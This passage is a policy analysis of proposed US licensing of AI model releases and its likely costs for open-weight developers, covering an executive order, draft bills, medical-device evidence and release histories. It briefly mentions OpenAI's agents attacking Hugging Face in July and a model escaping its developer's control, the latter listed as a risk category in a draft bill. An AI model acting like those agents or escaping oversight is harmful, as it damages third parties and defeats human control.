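Requiring government permission would reduce the value of an open release even if officials approved every application, because models become outdated while their developers wait. A review of a few weeks would reduce the value fairly little, but one as slow as the review of a new type of medical device could reduce it by more than half. The most serious threat to open developers is a permit with conditions that only a company hosting its model can meet. The United States has no general licensing requirement for releasing AI models, but in 2026 the government began reviewing some of the strongest models before release, and members of Congress proposed laws that would go further.

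### From registration to approval

Registration is the least demanding option, since a developer only has to tell the government that it exists and what kind of models it builds. Under a notice requirement, the developer must notify the government of each release but can go ahead once it has done so, as publishers of encryption code could after 2000. Under voluntary review, officials examine a model before release if the developer agrees. Mandatory approval is the only one of the four that is a release license, because it makes releasing a model illegal until an agency approves it.

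Some proposals require a review but not an approval. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a plan under which CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute objects that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. The deadline would still help developers by limiting how long they might have to wait.

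A stricter 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to an Energy Department program for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

The argument for mandatory approval is that some harms are too large to learn from afterwards. Mark and Scher point out that the United States created its aviation regulator in response to a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon, and they doubt society could recover in the same way from an AI system more capable than people. They would allow the release of frontier models, hosted or open, only when the government can assure the public that the models are safe. They also recognize the main practical difficulty, that agencies work slowly while AI changes quickly.

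### Four costs for the developer

Applying for permission has a fixed cost, because the developer needs lawyers, security staff and test results whatever the model is worth. A $2 million application would hardly matter to a company with billions in revenue, but it would use up 40% of a small laboratory's $5 million in assets. Lawmakers can avoid most of this problem by exempting small developers.

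Delay is harder to avoid. The estimates here assume that a model's monthly benefit halves every six months from the day the developer finishes it, even if nobody can use it yet. A release delayed by *t* months then brings only 2^(−*t*/6) of the benefit of an immediate release. A 30-day wait loses about 11% of the benefit, and a 7.2-month wait loses about 56%. Because the six-month half-life is an assumption, the table also shows the loss for a shorter and a longer one.

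| Wait | Loss if value halves every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| 30 days | 20% | 11% | 6% |
| 90 days | 50% | 29% | 16% |
| 7.2 months | 81% | 56% | 34% |

The developer in the opening section published because its $20 million gain exceeded its $12 million in expected costs. If a license delayed both open and hosted releases by 30 days, and both lost value at the same rate, the gain from publishing would fall to about $17.8 million and the developer would still publish. A 7.2-month delay would reduce the gain to $8.7 million, less than the expected costs, so the developer would withhold the weights.

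These losses are upper limits for two reasons. A developer can apply for permission while it is still running its own tests, so the review may not delay the release at all. And if the model is good at attacking software, a delay also prevents some harm, because software makers can use the time to fix flaws.

Uncertainty about approval deters a developer most before it has paid to train a model. Suppose a developer would gain $18 million from publishing a model and would have to spend $2 million to apply for permission. If it has already trained the model, applying is worthwhile when the chance of approval is better than one in nine. If it would still have to spend $12 million on training and has no other use for the model, it needs a 78% chance of approval to break even. An unpredictable agency would therefore deter some projects before they began, and those projects would not appear in a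 count of refused applications. A company that could sell hosted access after a refusal would lose less than a university or laboratory that trains models only to publish them.

The fourth cost comes from conditions attached to the permit. An agency might require the developer to watch for malicious users, cut them off, report what they do, or withdraw the model on request. Anthropic accepted a duty to report malicious activity in June 2026, as part of getting its models back. A publisher of weights can't meet such a duty for copies on other people's machines. Mark and Scher use nuclear licensing as one template for AI, and suggest requiring safety features such as air-gapping (keeping a system off outside networks) and protection against the theft of weights. These requirements make sense for a developer that means to keep its weights private, but nobody could meet them and also post the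 weights online.

An agency would have good reason to be stricter with open releases, because it could correct a mistaken approval of a hosted model but not of published weights. It could still set conditions that an open developer can meet, such as showing what the model can do after someone removes its safeguards, giving vetted researchers early access, and publishing the results. But if the agency rejected every model that can't be withdrawn after release, the license requirement would amount to a ban on open weights above the threshold, even for models whose benefits far exceed their harms.

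### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order that set up the current federal review on June 2, 2026. The order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who get it early.

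The government's access lasts up to 30 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. If a model loses half its value every six months, shortening the limit from 90 days to 30 cut the largest possible loss from 29% of the model's value to 11%.

However, under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, and a public release doesn't necessarily follow right away. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves, and concludes that press accounts of a 30-day review before public release were mistaken. The order's text supports this reading. A developer could spend 30 days with the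 government and then an unlimited time in the partner stage, but only as long as it kept agreeing to.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. The administration gave up little with this disclaimer because, as Just Security explains, the president could not have created a licensing system without authority from a statute, and the order cites no particular statute. Mark and Scher had already concluded that approval schemes in general would need such authority.

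A classified threshold adds to developers' uncertainty, since they have to ask whether a model is covered instead of looking it up. But the secrecy also makes the test harder to cheat on. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI startup, told Axios that laboratories could try to "game" benchmarks to get around regulation.

### The framework and open models

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* describes its contents. Companies can submit closed models for government review under agreed security terms. The framework takes a hands-off approach to open models and explicitly states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting them after release.

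That last assurance is weaker than it may seem, because officials could do little about weights once they were published. An open developer would care more about the days before publication, when the government could still ask it to wait. The general hands-off approach suggests that officials don't plan to ask, but a developer can't rely on the wording of a document it may never have seen.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that this treatment could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". But American developers of open models benefit from it too, so it favors open models in general more than Chinese companies in particular. It helps China mainly because, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios, the best open models and the best Chinese models largely overlap.

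Officials have also reportedly discussed making open releases easier for American companies when their models are no more capable than the leading Chinese ones. Such a rule would be a rough test of marginal risk, since a model adds little danger if anyone can already download an equally capable one. It would also make the capability limit for easier treatment depend on Chinese releases. If Moonshot or Alibaba published a stronger model, American developers could match it under the easier rules, but not surpass it. If China restricted its open releases, the limit would stop rising.

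### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of a release that changed at the government's request. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI opened the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had been planning an "open access launch", by which he meant general availability of a hosted model, not published weights. The Center for American Progress quotes both statements in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and adds that Axios reported the government's approval of a broad launch on July 8.

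The public therefore waited at least 12 days. If a model's value halves every six months, a 12-day delay loses about 4% of it, or less if the partners' early use counts. OpenAI said what it changed and why, so this is better evidence than a general complaint about regulation. It shows that a government request can delay a release and temporarily narrow it, but not that a request can stop one. The case also involved a hosted model rather than an open release.

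Investors and executives reacted strongly to a delay of only 12 days because they didn't know how long the next one would be. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky calls the change "hugely bearish". Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supports clear regulation but says "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". He objects to the uncertainty rather than the length of the delay, so a statute with a fixed deadline would answer much of his complaint.

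### Is this already licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement the "functional equivalent of a licensing regime" because the administration decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Its argument rests on the fact that the government disclaimed licensing on June 2, forced Anthropic's models offline on June 12, and asked OpenAI to limit its launch two weeks later. OpenAI could hardly have ignored what had happened to Anthropic. Lawyers reached a milder conclusion. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* warns that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, since a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

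The administration's order calls the framework voluntary, disclaims licensing, and presents the policy as a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) likewise describes the order as a way to advance American AI and strengthen cybersecurity. The framework is voluntary in the legal sense that no company breaks the law by releasing a model that the government hasn't reviewed.

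The export order against Anthropic was consistent with the text of the June 2 order. The June 2 order's disclaimer covers only what section 3 authorizes, and a later section preserves every power that agencies already had, including Commerce's power over exports. The think tank therefore overstates the conflict when it calls the export order a "stark contradiction" of the June 2 order. But this reading makes the text less reassuring, because a developer that skips the voluntary review can still receive an export order. The head of the Commerce bureau that issues those orders told Congress as much in July.

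"Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair but loose description of what the large companies that host their models face. A real licensing law would give them deadlines, written standards and a right to appeal, and the public order provides none of these. The description fits open releases poorly, because the framework leaves open models largely alone and export rules mostly stop applying once the weights are public. The government's remaining option is to send a letter before publication, which it could do only if it knew the release was coming.

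Some companies may prefer the informal system. Just Security argues that the leading laboratories can gain more from influencing officials' discretion than from a comprehensive law, because a system of trusted partners protects them from competitors. If so, open developers, whose releases let many small companies offer the same model, would be among the losers. This theory about motives only partly fits OpenAI's conduct, since the company said in June that it would ask Congress for mandatory evaluations.

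The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the order's disclaimer rejects an "FDA for AI", but its classified benchmark provides what such an agency would need first, a way to measure when a model has become dangerous. If Congress later required approval, part of the system for it would already exist.

### Four proposals for a federal law

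By early December 2026, three frontier AI bills were before members of Congress, and Anthropic had circulated its own draft. None of the four had become law. They differ most in what happens when it is unclear whether a model is dangerous.

| Proposal | Models covered | Before release | Who has to persuade whom | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Trained with over 10^26 operations; main duties only for developers above revenue and spending thresholds | Developer follows a published safety framework | Commerce has to order a suspension | Framework required a year after enactment, or later for new developers |
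| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Developer obtains approval | Developer has to satisfy the regulator | Approval comes first |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Frontier models | Government evaluators test the model | Developer has to meet federal standards, and Commerce can block release | Emergency powers almost at once, most other rules after 18 months |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier models | Independent evaluators assess the developer and its models periodically | Commerce has to convince a federal court | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours of finishing an assessment |

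The licenses in the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) are for auditors, although the act is sometimes called a licensing bill. The Commerce Department would license independent verification organizations, which would then assess how the largest developers manage catastrophic risk. The duties to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year don't require developers to wait for permission. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the bill also lets the secretary of commerce issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a developer's models, even for the developer's internal use.

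Representative Scott Franklin, who supports the bill, claims that it covers only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The bill's thresholds mostly support this claim. The independent assessments apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The safety framework and annual audit apply from $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending. A developer must meet both thresholds, so a laboratory that spent $2 billion and gave its models away could fall outside these duties because it had too little revenue. Commerce could raise the thresholds by rule (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

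These thresholds would also affect people who adapt open models. Under the bill, the original training run counts toward whether an altered model is a frontier model. A startup that spent $50,000 adapting a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would therefore have a frontier model of its own, but the startup would be far too small to owe the main duties.

Under the July text, making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deployment. The text also gives "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, which is a change in how a developer deploys a model that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had hosted a model safely for six months could not rely on its old assessment when it published the weights. That seems reasonable, since people can remove safeguards from the published copy, and the developer can complete the new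 assessment before publishing.

The bill's risk standard is unusually favorable to open releases. The test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. The definition does not limit benefits to the developer's revenue, so an assessor could count what hospitals and researchers gain from freely available weights. The bill is less clear about marginal risk. Help with making a weapon counts toward catastrophic risk only if it is "not publicly available", so a developer could argue that a Chinese open model already provides the same help to anyone. But a separate exclusion covers dangerous information only if people can find it in a source other than a foundation model, which suggests that help from rival models is not meant to count as publicly available.

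Trahan released a revised version of the bill in November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision sets a federal minimum for AI rules and adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that improve themselves. The July bill would have kept states from passing new laws on several of the same subjects.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, under which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. It is the proposal most likely to deter a beneficial open release, and also the most likely to stop a harmful one, because a model whose risks are unclear stays unpublished until the developer has resolved the doubt. The delay would depend on how fast the verifiers worked. As under FRONTIER, they would be independent organizations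 rather than government staff.

Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the strongest of the three bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as public use. A developer planning to publish a model would thus face a first test before its own staff could use it. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would include civil penalties, due process and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". It would also set a floor that states could build on, so a developer might need to meet state requirements in California as well as federal ones.

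Besides requiring permission, the SAFE AI draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This seems aimed at cases like the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It fits deliberate misuse less well. If a criminal orders a model to attack a hospital, the user intended the attack but the developer didn't, so liability would largely depend on whose intentions count.

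The clause could be expensive for a publisher of weights even if it excluded deliberate misuse. Thousands of strangers might run the model as an agent, with tools and instructions the publisher never saw, and some of those agents would do damage by accident. The publisher would need the law to shift responsibility to whoever altered or deployed the model, as European product law partly does. Government approval would not help much unless it also protected the publisher from claims for this damage.

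Anthropic's draft bill would put the burden on the government to justify blocking a model. Officials could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) gives the same thresholds.

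*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that Commerce would have to petition a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the independent evaluators. The evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could choose the least demanding one. Hashim argues that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. That is plausible for state governments, whose legislatures and courts could no longer suspend a model over catastrophic risk. For the federal government, it depends on whether Commerce would keep its export powers, which it used in June to get two models offline within a day.

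Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the court would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from allowing it. This is less one-sided than it sounds, because Commerce would already have to prove a grave risk to win. A more serious problem with open weights is that the best evidence of imminent danger usually comes from what people do with a model after release. The government can collect that evidence on a hosted model and then go to court, but with published weights it would have to prove imminent danger before anyone outside the developer had used the model, or else win an order that could not recall the copies already downloaded. Anthropic's head of federal affairs has said that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

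In September, Senate negotiators were considering a position between these: a bill that would let the government block a release and let the company then challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The government would not need a judge's permission first, so it could act in time to stop an open release. A developer that challenged the decision would have to wait for the lawsuit to end, which could easily take longer than the model's useful life.

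### Evidence from medical devices

No country has licensed open AI models long enough for anyone to measure the effect. Medical devices are one of the better comparisons, because the FDA must approve the riskiest ones before anyone can sell them. Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) compared the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk device with the companies that followed it.

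The first entrants spent 7.2 months, or 34%, longer in the approval process than followers, which implies that followers waited about 21 months and first entrants about 28. Stern estimated that this delay costs more than 7% of the total expense of bringing such a device to market. Small companies were less likely to be first, which fits the idea that they can least afford the wait, though they may also have had less money for research.

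For AI, the cause of the delay matters more than its length. Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but they fell meaningfully once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a type of device. So the first entrant seems to have waited largely because the agency was still working out what evidence to ask for. A regulator could avoid much of this delay by writing its standards for open releases before the first application arrived. A classified benchmark and an unpublished framework make the problem worse, because developers can't tell what evidence they will need.

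The leading open models are some months behind the closed ones, so by the time an open developer applied for permission, the regulator would probably have tested a hosted model with similar abilities. But it would have much less experience of judging what happens when anyone can remove the safeguards from a model that capable. The first open developer to apply might wait while officials decided how to test for that, and later applicants would benefit from what they decided.

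Stern's figures can't show how many AI releases a license would prevent, because the study measured how long applicants waited and doesn't count companies that never applied. A device can also sell for many years, so a 7.2-month delay adds only a modest share to its cost, while a model would lose 56% of its value in that time under the assumed half-life. The 7.2 months is only how much longer those who went first waited than followers did. If AI review took as long as device review did for followers, about 21 months, the model would lose 91% of its value before release.

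Approval can also make a product more valuable. A hospital can't easily tell whether an implant will fail in ten years, so it may buy a new implant only because the FDA has seen the evidence. Matthew Grennan and Robert Town (2020) weighed this benefit against the delay from testing for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. They compared the United States with Europe, which required less testing before sale, and estimated that the American requirements were close to the level that maximized total benefits, because doctors' better information was worth about as much as the harm from the delay.

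The same could happen with open models. A bank or a hospital that wants to run a model on its own computers has to worry about hidden flaws, and a credible government review might persuade it to go ahead. If the value of a release halves every six months, approval would have to raise that value by about 12% to make up for a 30-day wait, which seems possible for cautious customers, and by 130% to make up for a wait of 7.2 months.

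Open developers would get less of this benefit than device makers do. A device maker sells more units when doctors trust its product, but a publisher of weights may earn nothing from a hospital's confidence. Approval would also cover only the version that officials tested. Users could check that their copy matched the approved weights, but many of them want an altered version, and the approval would give them little assurance about that. The review would also have to be public, because customers can't draw much confidence from a classified test result. The present American system therefore imposes some of the delay of an approval process without providing the certificate.

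## Do AI release records show a chilling effect?

The records contain one clear case in which a developer cited the law as its reason for withholding open weights. In 2024 Meta excluded the European Union from its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text. The law in dispute protects personal data and does not address dangerous capabilities. In the other well-known decisions on open models up to late 2026, developers held back for safety or commercial reasons, gave no explanation, or published on schedule. The effect could still be larger than the records show, because a developer that quietly decides not to publish a model leaves no record of that decision.

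### Notable decisions from 2024 to 2026

The table lists a decision as stated legal deterrence if the developer named the law or regulators as its reason, and as possible deterrence if a rule gave the developer a motive to hold back but the developer stated no reason. It omits OpenAI's staged launch of GPT-5.6 because that launch concerned hosted access.

| Date | Decision | Explanation | Grade |
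|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Meta withholds multimodal Llama models from the EU | Meta blamed unpredictable regulation | Stated legal deterrence |
| July 2025 | Meta says it will be careful about which models it opens | Safety | Another cause |
| August 2025 | OpenAI publishes gpt-oss, which is weaker than its closed models | Safety, in part | Another cause |
| April 2026 | Meta launches Muse Spark without publishing its weights | Biological and other risks | Another cause |
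| June 2026 | Nvidia publishes Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open models increase demand for Nvidia's chips | No deterrence visible |
| July 2026 | Moonshot publishes Kimi K3 | The weights came out on the promised date | No deterrence visible |
| September 2026 | Meta leaves open whether it will publish Muse Spark 1.3 | None given | Possible deterrence |
| October 2026 | Meta publishes Muse Spark Open but keeps the stronger Muse Wonder closed | Security and performance | Another cause |

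Long delays can happen without any law. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares the timing of five releases. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it in 2019, years before SB 1047 or the EU's AI Act. The weights for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss all came out on launch day, and Kimi K3's followed 11 days after launch. These dates don't show whether a developer postponed the launch itself.

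### Meta and the European Union

Meta attributed its 2024 decision to "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), the dispute was over the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, not the AI Act. Meta wanted to train its models on public posts by its European users. In June 2024 it had to pause that training, and a couple of weeks later European privacy regulators sent it dozens of questions. Meta still planned to offer Europeans a larger, text-only Llama model.

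The United Kingdom's data protection law is nearly identical to the EU's, yet Meta planned to launch the multimodal model there because it saw less uncertainty. The comparison suggests that slow and unclear interpretation of the law deterred Meta more than its text did. But Meta was in a dispute with EU regulators, and withholding a popular product was also a way to put pressure on them.

The exclusion was narrower than the announcement suggested. The Llama 3.2 terms, as quoted in Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, denied rights to the multimodal models to people living in the EU and companies based there, but let Europeans use products that contained those models. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company based elsewhere could have its European staff work with the models and sell the results in the EU. Consumers therefore lost less than European companies, which could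 not build on the models. Meta put the same restriction on Llama 3.3 and Llama 4.

In August 2026 Meta published Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model with 30 billion parameters. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released it under Apache 2.0, an open-source license with no geographic limits. By then neither the GDPR nor the AI Act kept Meta from offering Europeans a small multimodal open model.

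### Meta's turn toward closed models

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began to prepare the public for closed models in July 2025. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that he cited the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Meta released Muse Spark, a closed model, in April 2026. Fortune (2026) described it as even more proprietary than rivals' paid models because Meta used it mostly in its own products and planned to give only selected partners direct access. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

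Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, later told Bloomberg that Muse Spark had "triggered some high risk areas", particularly biological risk, early in training, according to Telecomlive's *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy*. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judged the remaining risk acceptable for use within the Meta AI service. That fits Wang's account, because Meta could monitor the model there.

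Meta also had a commercial reason. According to a news report carried by WDEZ, the poor reception of Llama 4 in 2025 forced the company to change its strategy. A company that has fallen behind may not want to give its next model to competitors.

California's SB 53 could have reinforced Meta's caution. If the law covered Muse Spark and Meta's published safety plan ruled out an open release, publishing the weights would have been illegal. But the law is unlikely to have decided the matter, because the fine would have been trivial for Meta and Meta wrote the plan itself.

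Meta then partly reversed course. In August 2026 Zuckerberg published an essay that called for removing "the hurdles that make it harder for American open source models to compete" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Nolan mentions disadvantages in training data, and WDEZ adds distillation policies and the difficulty of building data centers. These hurdles affect building a model, whereas export controls, liability and licensing could penalize its release.

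Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the larger open release on October 15. Meta had given the model extra safety training and found that it met the release thresholds in its own safety framework. But Meta kept its newest model, Muse Wonder, closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports Wang's explanation that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons.

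Meta and OpenAI now both publish models weaker than their best ones. Outsiders can't tell from this alone whether safety, revenue or fear of lawsuits matters most. Meta has also given its independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether releases meet them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). If the board delays a model, outsiders could easily mistake the delay for an effect of regulation.

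### Releases that went ahead

OpenAI's gpt-oss is weak evidence of legal deterrence. Commey reports that OpenAI retrained the model to behave maliciously and tested the result before publishing it. A company might do this to show that it had been careful in case it was sued, but it might also do it because it was worried about harm.

Nvidia published Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, in June 2026, the same month the government forced Anthropic's models offline. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) gives its score on a broad index of AI capability as 47.7, against 53.9 for Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6. Since a stronger Chinese model was already available, Nvidia could argue that its own added little risk. The release therefore doesn't show that a developer would publish an American model clearly ahead of every other open model.

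Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on July 27, 2026, the date it had promised, even though US officials had threatened sanctions after the model's launch. Waiting to publish the weights had an obvious commercial advantage, because Moonshot could sell access for 11 days before anyone else could host the model, but it may have had other reasons to wait.

Chinese law also gives companies less reason to withhold weights than one might expect. According to Commey, China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public. Providers of these services have duties on content, data and privacy, and sometimes need a security assessment. The rules' stated scope excludes research and internal use. A Chinese company may therefore face heavier duties for running a chatbot in China than for publishing weights that foreigners download.

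### Reasons to stay closed under any law

A company can lose money by publishing a model even if nobody sues it. According to Commey, hosted access protects subscription revenue, provides data about how people use the model, and keeps customers dependent on the provider. Commey concludes that a laboratory may restrict a model more than would be best for society because it collects the profits from restriction and ignores what outside defenders lose. A company may also publish too readily if an open model undercuts a competitor's product and the harm from misuse falls on strangers.

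High training costs strengthen the commercial motive. A company with another large business can give a model away more easily than one that must repay investors by selling access to it. Meta expected to spend as much as $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, but it also has advertising revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public that year, so they had to prove that their models could make money.

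Older models help to separate these motives. The developer has already paid to train them, and if newer open models are more capable, publishing an old one adds little danger. As the Manhattan Institute paper noted, the leading American laboratories still keep their older models closed, partly for fear of distillation. A developer that hosts its model can limit how many answers a rival collects for training and close suspicious accounts, but a rival that has the weights can privately generate as many answers as it likes.

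Old models pose little danger, so safety is a less convincing reason to keep them closed than it is for new models. Protecting revenue and preventing distillation are more likely motives. Legal risk could still be decisive, because even a small chance of a lawsuit is enough to stop a company that expects to gain almost nothing from publishing an outdated model.

Some developers also stage their releases by choice. According to SmarterX, Thinking Machines, an AI company led by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, has published a plan that starts with monitored access and ends with open weights. Under the plan, access widens only when the evidence supports it. Counting all the time between a model's launch and the release of its weights as regulatory delay would therefore overstate the law's effect.

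### Trading antitrust protection for open releases

The Manhattan Institute paper proposes giving the leading laboratories protection from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, in exchange for publishing. The laboratories have asked Congress for this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats such as theft and distillation. Felstead (2025) argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even safety cooperation that clearly benefits the public.

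Under the proposal, a laboratory that claimed the protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passed an independent risk evaluation. American open releases are now voluntary and irregular, so startups can't plan around them, which is one reason many build on Chinese models.

Suppose a laboratory would lose $40 million in sales by publishing a year-old model, and would face another $5 million in compliance and expected legal costs. Repealing every rule would save it only the $5 million, so it would still keep the model closed. If the proposal gave it a right to cooperate with competitors worth $60 million, it would come out $15 million ahead by publishing. The proposal could therefore lead the laboratory to publish even though deregulation would not.

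The antitrust offer also has weaknesses. A laboratory that valued the protection at only $30 million would refuse it. Congress would have to define "capable", or companies could meet the schedule with models that nobody wanted. Victims of misuse could still sue a publisher, so the liability problem would remain. The risk evaluation would also add some delay and uncertainty, though only for companies that chose to take part.

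### The July 2026 letter

Industry warnings about restrictions on open models are much easier to find than examples of models those restrictions have stopped. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which 25 companies and organizations published on July 24, asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". It accepts that open weights carry real risks, but argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

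The letter came four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware. The letter does not name any model that a developer withheld because of a law, so it can't show how often legal rules have prevented a release.

The original signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Hugging Face and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Tom's Hardware wrote that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model and that the model developers among them already published weights. That description fits Meta poorly, because it had launched the closed model Muse Spark three months earlier.

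Many of the signatories would profit from more open releases. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out that every additional model people run creates demand for Nvidia's chips. Dell sells servers, Microsoft rents out computing power, and software companies that build on open models avoid paying a closed provider's prices. These interests give the signatories a reason to exaggerate the danger of regulation, though they don't make their arguments wrong.

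Willison (2026) recounts in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft organized the letter and that 235 companies had signed it by August 2. The longer list of signatories in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* includes Amazon, Google and OpenAI. Google and OpenAI mostly sell closed models, so their support is harder to explain by self-interest. But signing required little of them and did not commit them to publish anything.

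Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it published its own position, saying it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models but wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Amodei has argued for caution because nobody can take back published weights. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because open models compete with the access it sells. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that critics such as David Sacks warn that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which rules meant to improve safety protect the largest companies from competitors.

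### The EU's threshold as a test

The EU's AI Act offers a better way to look for a chilling effect than statements from either side. Since August 2025, companies that put new general-purpose models on the European market have had to document them for regulators and for businesses that build on them. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose "systemic risk". The act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, but developers can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models.

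Developers of models above the threshold must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure their systems. Kitson puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover, or $3 billion for a company with a turnover of $100 billion. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta had not decided whether to publish Muse Spark 1.3, and noted that the exemption does not cover frontier models. That gives Meta a possible motive to withhold the model, but Constantin offers no evidence that Meta acted on it.

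It is doubtful that Muse Spark Open will qualify for the exemption, although Kitson's article presents it as a model that will use it. Meta released it under its own license with limited commercial terms, which may not count as free and open-source. The model may also be strong enough to pose systemic risk, which would rule out the exemption under any license. Muse Glimmer is a better candidate because it is small and has a standard license.

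If the act deters large open releases, some developers should train models just small enough to stay below 10^25 operations, a pattern economists call bunching. Suppose that without the act, a model near this threshold would be equally likely to fall just below or just above it. At least 16 out of 20 such models would then fall below it by chance only 0.6% of the time, but at least 4 out of 5 would do so 19% of the time. Only a few companies train open models this large, so a real effect could easily go unnoticed.

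Closed models would make a useful comparison group. A closed developer must document its model even below the threshold, whereas an open developer that crosses the threshold loses its exemption and takes on the systemic-risk duties at once. If the act causes the bunching, the bunching should be stronger among open models. Equal bunching in both groups may instead be due to similar budgets or a shortage of chips.

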